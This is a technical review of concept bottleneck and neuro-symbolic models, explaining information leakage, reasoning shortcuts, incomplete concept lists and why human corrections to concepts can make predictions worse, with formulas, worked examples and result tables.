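The true concept doesn't help with the task, because each half of the plane contains both answers equally often. All four scores fall on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the scores also distinguish the four clusters, and a second network can learn which answer goes with each cluster. In the actual experiment, the clusters were spread out, and task accuracy was 49.5% with hard concepts and 85.6% with soft ones.

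Adding concepts makes this worse, even if they are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random flat cut through the space of possible images, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. With one such concept, soft scores correctly predicted whether the digit was odd or even 59.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.7% with ten concepts and 92.4% with a hundred, not far below the 99% for a network that saw the pixels. Each score gives an image's position along one more direction, and enough positions locate the image almost completely. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states formally that if *d* numbers describe each image and weighted sums of them can separate the classes, then a number of random concepts proportional to *d* will, with high probability, keep the classes separable.

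Hard random concepts also improved, from 55.8% to 78.3%, but for a different reason. The true labels of a hundred random cuts contain a good deal of information about where an image lies, so a predictor that uses them isn't exploiting anything hidden in the scores.

The random cuts are the more worrying result for anyone hoping to direct a system through its concepts. A bottleneck with many concepts can be accurate even if their meanings have nothing to do with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well. That doesn't mean tremors and Parkinson's are strongly related in the data.

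### Two kinds of leakage

Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's score for it, and *Y* the correct answer. *Task leakage* means that the score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the four-cluster example, the true concept shares 0 bits of information with the answer, but if the clusters are tight, the score shares 1 bit, which is all the information the answer contains.

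*Interconcept leakage* means that the score contains more information about a different concept than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad j \neq i$$

If the index *j* were replaced by *i*, the condition could never hold, because *I*(*C*ᵢ;*C*ᵢ) is the entire uncertainty about concept *i*, and no score can contain more information about the concept than that.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows both kinds at once. The input depends on three independent random numbers, and the task is to predict whether at least two are positive. The model has concepts for only the first two signs. These determine the answer when they agree, but when they disagree the answer depends on the third sign, so a model that knows only the first two can be right at most 75% of the time. (The paper gives this limit as about 83%, but its network scored 75% when trained on the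 true values.) A jointly trained bottleneck with these two concepts exceeded 90% when the weight λ on the concept loss was small. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the third sign fairly well, although the three signs are independent. The researchers then added an unlabeled unit, hoping that the model would store the missing concept there, but it did not do so consistently.

Joint training thus encourages leakage, because the answer loss rewards any useful information that fits into the scores. An incomplete concept list strengthens this effect. Such incompleteness is also why Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful.

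Neither formula detects a reversed score, which is like the friend who always names the wrong side of the coin.

### Ways of measuring it

The parity test works because we know how well a predictor could do from the true concepts alone. For real tasks, researchers can estimate this by training a predictor on the true concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues did this for the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using one concept at a time. Predictors given a concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with a single concept unit had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The joint models used λ = 1, the value that Koh and colleagues had chosen.

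The sequential models had lower errors than the true-concept predictor on nine of the ten concepts, which fits the later finding that models trained without the task also leak information. Margeloiu and colleagues, however, considered the sequential models close to that predictor and so largely free of this problem.

This comparison can miss leakage. With all ten concepts, the true-concept predictor had an error of 0.16, far below that of any bottleneck model. The models' mistakes in predicting the concepts raised their error more than leakage could have lowered it, so the comparison does not show whether they leaked.

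Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the information directly. Their task score for concept *i* is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 in the four-cluster example. Their interconcept score compares how much information two of the model's scores share with how much the two true concepts share. Across eight test settings, the task score's correlation with the accuracy that models lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. It also reported leakage in hard, independently trained models, which by construction have none.

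A score computed one concept at a time can overlook information that appears only when two concepts are read together, like whether two coins match. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore measure how much the whole set of scores adds for someone who already knows every true concept:

$$I(Y; \hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C)$$

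To estimate leakage, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's scores, then compare how well the two predict the answer. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. But they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, though the true amount of information can't be.

Other tests use concepts that should be useless for predicting the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) takes the concepts whose true values correlate least with the answer and checks whether the model's scores for them predict the answer better than the true values do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model on shuffled concept labels. If the model relies on what its concepts mean, it should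 then do no better than chance.

A low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues applied the two scores of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, one design scored almost zero. It predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so hiding extra information in the concepts would not improve its predictions.

### Why concept accuracy misses it

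Concept accuracy records only whether a score falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. It misses leakage, which is extra information in where the score falls within that side. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, with λ at 0.1 and at 0.01. Both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy, so neither measure could distinguish them. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ at 0.1 lost no task accuracy, but the other model's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a predictor trained on the true concepts.

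### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes the intermediate values that can carry hidden information. Training the answer predictor on true concept values, as in the independent scheme, leaves the extra information in the scores, but the predictor doesn't learn to use it. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only sound way to train a bottleneck. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that the predictor then learns from clean values but has to work with noisy ones.

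*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) reports how these choices affect accuracy on three tasks. The first is recognising digits from concepts such as thickness, length and slant. The second is the bird task with only 45 of the 112 attributes, and the third is predicting whether intensive-care patients survive. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

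| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.3 | 56.1 | 82.7 |
| Independent, soft | 45.1 | 53.7 | 82.6 |
| Sequential, soft | 52.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Joint, soft, λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| No bottleneck | 99.99 | 84.4 | 92.7 |

The first three models use equally accurate concepts (89.9% on digits). The joint model's concepts are less accurate (83.4%), but it identifies 98% of the digits correctly, supposedly from their thickness, length and slant. Most of its 52-point lead over the hard model probably never came from those concepts, so it is misleading to count the whole gap as accuracy lost by making a model use only its concepts. Raising λ to 100 lowered the joint model's digit accuracy to 56.1%. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in soft models only to a certain level, and that setting λ too high can reduce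 task performance or even increase leakage again.

Hard concepts discard genuine uncertainty, which can lower accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one of the two answers goes with points whose concept is impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept is the best clue to the answer. Accuracy with hard concepts was 51.9%. The researchers then ran the concept network many times with random units switched off, rounded the result of each run, and averaged the rounded results. This raised accuracy to 95.2% and kept the parity test at 50.2%. Averaging the unrounded probabilities instead brought the leakage back.

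Separating the concepts has worked less well. Concept whitening makes the units uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as *x* and *x*² do when *x* is symmetric around zero. Each whitened unit also holds a grid of values rather than a single number. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened model on the digits 1 to 6 and found that a small network could identify the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" from any one unit with over 95% accuracy.

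Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, built a model that learns *disentangled* representations, in which each unit should follow one underlying factor of the image. The model also rejects images that look unlike its training data, giving no answer for them. They trained it on only 4s and 5s and tested it on the other eight digits. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, an ordinary bottleneck leaked about 28% and their model about 2%. Without rejection, their model leaked about 30%, so disentangling alone didn't help. The model rejected about 85% of the test images, which is reasonable for digits absent from training, but it means that the model prevented leakage by not answering. When test images resembled training images, it was about as accurate as a bottleneck.

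Ragkousis and Parbhoo confine leakage instead of removing it. They first train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on the true concepts. Where the tree can't divide a group of cases any further, they let it split on the soft scores of the concepts it has already used. The information gained from any such split measures the leakage there. In one case, the true attributes could not separate two woodpecker species, but the extended tree separated them by whether the model gave a solid breast pattern a probability of at least 70%. A user can see that rule and decide whether to trust it. On the birds, this method raised a hard tree's accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.4%, while a tree with free use of the soft scores reached 55.6%.

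### What happens to a correction

The four-cluster example also shows how a truthful correction can make a correct answer wrong. A point at height 1 has a score of 0.73, and the second network has learned to map scores near 0.73 to the answer 0, which is correct. A person confirms that the point is in the upper half and enters 1. The closest score in the network's training was 0.88, which it maps to the answer 1, so the output is now wrong. The same happens at height −1 when the person enters 0. If someone confirms the concept for every point, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every concept prediction was already correct.

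Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. Its concept list includes tumour grade but not whether the cancer has spread, and the model may store signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then erases those signs without knowing it.

Doctors would rarely correct every concept, and correcting only a few has its own risks. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set *S* of concepts as the change in average loss:

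$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

Here *R*_S is the loss after replacing the concepts in *S* with their true values, and *R*_∅ is the loss with no corrections. A positive η means that supplying the true values made the answers worse. In their experiments, harm was greater when the concept list was less complete. Training a model to do well when every concept is correct reduced the harm from full correction. It did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction, because that training never covers the mixtures of true and predicted values that partial correction produces. They therefore added a penalty whenever a step in a series of corrections increases the loss. Together, the two kinds of training made harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder, with little change in concept or task accuracy.

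## Correct driving decisions from confused concepts

A model can give the right answers while its concepts are wrong. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A network reports whether a camera image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian, and a fixed rule stops the car if the network reports either one. Suppose the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so none of its driving decisions expose the mistake.

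Then someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. When the ambulance approaches a pedestrian, the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. Marconato and colleagues call this kind of solution a *reasoning shortcut*. The model fits the training answers as well as any model could, but its concepts do not match the true ones.

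In their overview of this research, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that shortcuts also undermine safety checks. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is on. The proof could be valid, but it wouldn't show that the car stops for pedestrians if the concept represents something else.

### Why more data may not help

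The car is a *neuro-symbolic* system, in which a neural network predicts concepts and rules turn them into answers. It resembles a concept bottleneck model, except that people write the second part instead of training it. Developers usually train such systems on answers alone, because concept labels are expensive. In DeepProbLog, a widely studied system of this type, the probability of an answer *y* for an image *x* is

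$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y}p(c\mid x)$$

where *c* is a combination of concept values and β(*c*) is the answer that the rules assign to it. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light. The network gives a probability of 0.90 to "pedestrian only", 0.05 to "red light only", 0.03 to "both" and 0.02 to "neither". The probability of stopping is 0.98. If the network exchanges the first two numbers, it is still 0.98. The training loss depends only on that total, so it is the same for both networks, however many images the developers collect.

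### Twenty-seven readings of the road

With two concepts, the road can be in four situations: empty, a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both together. The car can go only when the road is empty, so the network has to label that situation correctly. The car must stop in the other three, so the network can label each of them as any of the three. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to label the situations that fit every driving decision. One is the intended labeling and the other 26 are shortcuts.

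Some shortcuts are more dangerous than others. With 15 of the 27 readings, the ambulance would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian in the road. With another 8, it would stop for pedestrians but also for a red light alone. The remaining 4 handle every emergency correctly and differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present.

The table shows how many readings survive when a designer adds something to the driving decisions.

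| Addition | Readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Both concept labels, in one of the three stopping situations | 9 |
| Both concept labels, in two of them | 3 |
| Both concept labels, in all three | 1 |
| Only the "pedestrian" label, in every situation | 4 |
| The ambulance's decisions, as a second task | 4 |
| A requirement to report different situations differently | 6 |
| Each concept depends only on its own true variable | 1 |
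| Each concept depends on one true variable, but the names may be swapped | 2 |

Each situation with both labels divides the number of possible readings by three. Labelling only pedestrians leaves the same four readings as training on the ambulance's decisions. A designer who knows which confusion would be dangerous can therefore prevent it without labelling everything.

Separating the concepts can work without any concept labels. Suppose the "red light" report can depend only on red lights and the "pedestrian" report only on pedestrians. Both reports must be off when the road is empty. A red light alone then has to switch on the "red light" report, because nothing else can stop the car, and the same goes for pedestrians. But this assumes that the designer knows which report responds to which variable. Otherwise the network can report every red light as a pedestrian and vice versa, and still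 drive correctly.

### When the answers determine the concepts

The same counting works for any fixed set of rules. Let *g* be the true combination of concept values and α(*g*) the combination that the network reports. Marconato and colleagues show that the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big]-1$$

The sum runs over every reading α the network could learn. The bracket is 1 if the reading gives the right answer throughout training and 0 otherwise, and the −1 removes the intended reading from the count. Separate concept extractors reduce the number of readings in the sum. Further tasks add conditions a reading must meet, and concept labels require α(*g*) = *g* wherever someone has supplied them.

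If the network can learn any reading and every combination occurs in training, each answer shared by *M* combinations multiplies the number of readings by *M*^*M*. For the car, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 readings. If the green light becomes a third concept, and the car may go only with a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop" and the number of readings rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

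Concepts are *identifiable* if every model that fits the answers perfectly has learned the true concepts. For an unrestricted network trained on answers alone, this requires a different answer for every combination of concepts. The car would need a different response to each of the four situations, but it only stops or goes. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that the concepts are identifiable if the count of shortcuts is zero and several assumptions hold. The image must determine the true concepts, the concepts must determine the answer, and data must be unlimited. Dividing probability between two readings with different answers must also not make the network more certain of its answer. DeepProbLog meets this last condition, but some other systems may not.

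When several interpretations of the concepts fit the rules and nothing else excludes the wrong ones, someone has to label concepts. In the worst case, labelling each concept separately is not enough, because a flexible network can match the labels on every labelled combination of concepts and still misreport the unlabelled combinations. Every combination must then be labelled, and with 21 yes-or-no concepts there can be about two million.

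Shortcuts also depend on the choice of training examples. Suppose a model learns to add digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the images of 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the first new sum fixes the 5 and the other sums then fix the remaining digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces many shortcuts to examples that are not connected in this way, and others to symmetries in the rules themselves. Designers can look for both causes before training. Software described in the overview estimates the number of shortcuts from the rules and the combinations in the data.

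For models that apply one network to each object separately, one guarantee does not need unlimited data. It requires that when all the objects in an input are the same, the answer determines which object it is. Addition meets this requirement, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all have different sums. As the model's error on sums of two digits approaches zero, its error on the digits therefore shrinks too, at worst in proportion to the square root of the error on the sums.

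### Wrong meanings and hidden information

A reasoning shortcut can involve leakage, as when a "red light" report also covers pedestrians, but it can also occur without leakage. If the task is to say whether two independent random bits differ, a network that reports both bits reversed always gives the right answer, and its reports contain no extra information. Rounding the concept scores does not fix this. Measuring concept accuracy reveals the problem if the true labels are available, although it does not detect leakage.

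Corrections also affect the two failures differently. If the rule is fixed and correct, correcting every concept always produces the right decision, but correcting only one can be dangerous. Suppose the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, and a passenger truthfully tells the car that there is no red light. The rule's input now contains neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the car keeps driving despite the pedestrian.

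### Experiments with digits and real traffic

Marconato and colleagues trained three neuro-symbolic systems on data covering every combination of concepts, and kept 30 models of each system that fitted the answers almost perfectly. One task was to say whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. All 90 models learned shortcuts, although the network received the true bits. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the models learned shortcuts, depending on the system. When the researchers made the models process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task.

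Separate processing was not enough when training covered only some combinations. In another task, the models were trained on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and each pair was either all even or all odd. This let a model swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both false positives and misses, was 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits. Concept labels alone barely changed these scores. Adding a term that encourages the model to use all the digit values raised the digit score to 88.0, and also requiring the model to reconstruct the image raised it to 96.2.

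A second task helped even more on another set of digit pairs. DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned only to add them and 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them. When it learned both, it scored 99.8.

Other researchers have needed very few labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4 to 96 on the task with even and odd pairs, and from 25 to 94 on a task with patterns of geometric shapes. The method compares an image's representation with those of the labelled examples and favours the closest concept. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a labelled image of each digit fixes what that digit looks like, which lets the learner choose between readings that otherwise fit equally well. This only works if images of the same concept have similar representations, which is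 much easier to achieve for digits than for street scenes.

For a more realistic test, Marconato and colleagues used a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules exclude contradictory outputs, such as stopping and moving forward at once.

| Model | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
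| With a term that spreads concept predictions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained from labels alone, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Bottleneck with extra unlabelled concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points and lowered its action score by about 3. Someone choosing between these models by action score would therefore have picked one with worse concepts. The bottleneck in the last row scored well on both, but its unlabelled concepts are a side channel, and nothing forces its answers to obey the traffic rules.

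A low concept score does not prove that a model has taken a shortcut, because some concepts are hard to detect. Even the models trained with concept labels scored only about 60, partly because of errors in the labels. In many scenes where the correct action was to turn left, annotators had marked the concepts that justify the turn as absent. But the 21-point improvement suggests that much of DeepProbLog's original error arose because the rules did not fully determine the concepts. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels predicted the same combination of concepts in every scene. According to the overview, neither concept labels nor the method with one example per concept has removed all shortcuts on this dataset.

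Without concept labels, researchers can still look for unreliable concepts by training several models and comparing the concepts they learn. If one model confuses pedestrians with red lights and another does the reverse, their disagreement shows which concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks to disagree about concepts where they can while still giving the right answers. Their disagreement can also help people choose which concepts to label first.

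### When the rule is learned too

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, training also determines the rule from concepts to answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A model can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule and still give the right answers. If nobody labels the concepts, their names are arbitrary, so the researchers accept any renaming that the rule consistently undoes. Any other combination of concepts and rule that fits the answers is a *joint reasoning shortcut*. If there are no such shortcuts, under assumptions like those for fixed rules, a model that fits perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, up to renaming.

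More shortcuts are possible when the rule is learned than when it is fixed. In a small version of the task of telling whether the sum of two digits is odd, a fixed rule allows 63 shortcuts and a learned rule allows about 111,000. Most of the shortcuts with a learned rule differ only in how the rule treats concept values that the network never outputs. Without these duplicates there are about 127, roughly twice as many as with a fixed rule.

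The table compares DeepProbLog, which is given the correct rule, with a bottleneck model that has to learn it. Neither had concept labels. The last column is the F1 score of the learned rule when applied to the true concepts.

| Task | Rule | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Given | 98 | 99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | Learned | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Is the sum odd? | Given | 99 | 43 | – |
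| Is the sum odd? | Learned | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Classes of 3D scenes | Given | 99 | 25 | – |
| Classes of 3D scenes | Learned | 99 | 19 | 1 |

Addition has no shortcuts when the model processes each digit separately, and both models learned the digits without digit labels. The other two tasks have shortcuts, and both models learned poor concepts on them. On the odd-sum task, some of the other systems with learned rules used only about two of the ten digit values, enough to record whether a digit is odd.

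Concept labels solve only part of this problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on the odd-sum task but left out every pair in which an even digit came before an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reporting 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtracting the second number from the first. For the missing pairs, this gives −1 instead of 1. With complete concept labels, the model's F1 score for answers was 97 on the kinds of pairs it trained on but only 40 on the missing pairs. Training the rule directly on true concepts and their correct answers, without concept labels, left the score on the missing pairs at 1. Combining this training with concept labels raised it to 97.

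Complete concept labels can therefore determine what a bottleneck's concepts mean, but not how the model combines them. A model that grades knee X-rays could correctly recognise bone spurs and narrowed joints, yet still give the wrong grade when a knee has a combination of features that never appeared in training.

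## Recognising birds when most attributes are missing from the list

A model can represent every listed concept correctly, combine the concepts correctly and still fail because the list lacks a concept it needs. The original bird task avoids this problem because its 112 attributes give each of the 200 species a unique profile. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a harder version, which keeps a random quarter of the 28 groups of attributes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven remaining groups as bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. These groups contain 22 concepts, none of them for size or wing colour, but a model must still tell all 200 species apart.

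### What the list leaves out

A list of concepts is *complete* if the image *X* adds almost nothing about the answer *Y* for someone who already knows the true concepts *C*:

$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$$

Suppose a picture shows two fair coins, A and B, and the answer is "yes" only if both show heads. The list contains only A. If A shows tails, the answer is "no" and no information is missing. If A shows heads, the answer depends entirely on B, so one bit is missing. The two cases are equally likely, so on average half a bit is missing. A predictor that knows only A is always right in the first case and right half the time in the second, so its accuracy is at most 75%. Always answering "no" also scores 75%, even though A provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer. Accuracy can therefore fail to show how much a concept contributes.

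For the birds, Marcou and colleagues estimated the limit by fitting a weighted sum to the true concept values. They did the same for photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with a full list of 85 concepts and a short list of 9. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before anyone corrects a concept.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
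|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic model | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

The true values of the 22 concepts are enough to identify 84.9% of the birds, but the hard bottleneck identifies only 47.9%. Most of its errors therefore come from mispredicted concepts rather than missing ones. A long list gives some protection against these mistakes, because a wrong bill shape matters less when a hundred other attributes point to the right species.

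The two designs below the hard bottleneck in the table let extra information through, which can make up for wrong concepts as well as missing ones. On the animals with 9 concepts, both designs score about 92%, far above the 76.2% that a weighted sum of the true concepts can reach, so they must be using information outside the list. On the birds, the residual model must also be using such information, because it exceeds 90% once someone has corrected all 22 concepts, which is higher than those concepts alone allow.

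### Four ways to let the missing information through

The simplest design adds a *side channel*, a set of unlabelled units alongside the concept units. The second part of the model takes both as input. When a person corrects a concept, that concept's unit changes, but the side channel's values, computed from the image, stay the same. Models with this layout are called hybrid bottlenecks. Steerling-8B, a language model trained on labelled concepts, also has a residual of this kind.

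*Concept embedding models* put the extra information inside the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability *p*:

$$z = p\,z_{\text{present}} + (1-p)\,z_{\text{absent}}$$

If the model gives "hooked bill" a probability of 0.3, it passes on the sum of 0.3 times the "present" list and 0.7 times the "absent" list. If a person changes the probability to 1, the model drops the "absent" list and passes on only the "present" one. That list also comes from the image, so it may still contain hints about wing colour.

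A third method changes the training by replacing randomly chosen concepts with their true values at each step, typically a quarter of them in concept embedding models. This trains the answer predictor to combine true concepts with the extra information. After training, the effect of a correction still depends on the underlying design, so correcting a concept leaves a separate side channel unchanged.

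A frozen side channel may contradict the corrected concept. Marcou and colleagues address this in their residual stochastic model, published in October 2026, which describes the concept scores and the residual scores for each image by one joint Gaussian distribution. The distribution has a mean μ for every score and a matrix Σ that records how the scores vary together. When a person changes the concept scores from their predicted means μ_c to corrected values *z*_c, the residual's mean becomes

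$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a concept's score has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with one residual unit is 0.5. Correcting the score to 2 raises it by 3, so the residual unit's mean rises by 1.5. If the covariance were zero, the residual unit's mean would not change. Marcou and colleagues warn that this can happen in practice, because two scores may rise and fall together from one image to the next while having little covariance within any single image. Their experiments vary the training loss and the size of the residual, but do not isolate how much updating the residual helps.

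### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that treating leakage as a defect, as most researchers do, makes bottlenecks impractical. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need, so nearly all real lists are incomplete. A model confined to such a list cannot use the missing information, and user studies suggest that people value accuracy above interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that designers should let this information through as long as corrections still work, and calls this *benign leakage*.

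The definition splits the representation of each concept into two parts. A correction replaces the first part, *C̄*ᵢ, and leaves the remainder, *R*ᵢ, alone. Leakage counts as benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders together, *R*, to contain what the list lacks:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

*Localization* requires the useful information about a concept to sit in the part that a correction replaces:

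$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Here −*i* stands for all the concepts except *i*. With the two coins, sufficiency means that *R* contains the outcome of B. Localization means that *R* doesn't contain a copy of A, since a correction to A could then have no effect on the model. The second formula only approximates this. Even if *R* contains only B, A provides 0.5 bits of information to someone who knows B and 0.31 bits to someone who doesn't, so the two sides differ even though *R* contains no copy of A.

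To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the model's error on the answer after the program has replaced every predicted concept with the true one:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

If the answer predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this term can reach for a given representation is the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

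$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C)$$

*H*(*Y*|*C*) depends only on the data, so training can lower the total only by putting more of the missing information into *R*. In the coin example, the term starts at half a bit and falls to zero when *R* reveals B.

The term also reaches zero if *R* contains the finished answer, and such a model would ignore every correction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that training tends to find simple solutions. The corrected pass already supplies the true concepts, and reading them should be simpler than copying them into the side channel. This is a hypothesis, but an experiment supports it. An ordinary network received no direct training to predict concepts, and its only exposure to them came from overwriting 22 of its neurons with the true concept values when computing the extra term. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons' own values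 came to partially match their assigned concepts, with a score of 80.8% where chance is 50%.

### The result on 22 concepts

The main test compared a hybrid bottleneck with an independent bottleneck, chosen because it exploits little leaked information. The hybrid had 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones, and was trained with the extra term. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Concept scores measure how often a model ranks a picture that has an attribute above one that lacks it. These were almost equal, at 93.7% for the hybrid and 93.9% for the independent model.

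Correcting more concepts raised the large hybrid's accuracy only when the extra term was included. After several corrections, the hybrid with the term did better than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own design. With 500 residual units and no extra term, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged, but with the term the model responded to corrections about as well as one with 20 residual units.

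The extra term does not fix an ordinary joint bottleneck, because correcting a concept still erases any other information its score carried. Leakage can be benign only if the model keeps the leaked information somewhere that a correction does not overwrite. On the animal dataset with 9 concepts, a joint bottleneck trained with the term started out more accurate than the independent bottleneck, then lost accuracy as more concepts were corrected.

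Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the hybrid uses concepts in the same way as the independent model. Both score each species with a weighted sum, so the five units with the largest weights for each species can be compared across the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. The hybrid's agreement with the independent model is far above chance, since picking five of its 522 units at random would give an average overlap of about 0.05.

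### How far the argument holds

The comparison of weights leaves out most of the side channel. Five concepts can have the largest weights while 500 smaller weights together contribute more to the answer. Concept units also range only from 0 to 1, while the unlabelled units have no such limit, so an unlabelled unit with a small weight can contribute more than a concept with a large one. The overlap shows that the two models rank the named concepts similarly, but it is weak evidence of how much of the decision depends on those concepts.

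The two conditions also don't guarantee that corrections help. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove this with an example. The concept *C* and an omitted factor *U* are fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the answer is *C* + 2*U*. The side channel records whether *U* differs from the *predicted* concept, and the model works out *U* by comparing that record with the concept value.

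Suppose both coins show heads, so the answer is 3, but the model predicts tails for *C*. The side channel holds "different", so the model infers that *U* is heads and answers 0 + 2 = 2. A person then correctly changes *C* to heads. The side channel still holds "different", so the model now infers that *U* is tails and answers 1 + 0 = 1. The correction has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Giving *U* more weight in the answer can make the harm arbitrarily large, while localization still holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, provided concept mistakes are rare enough.

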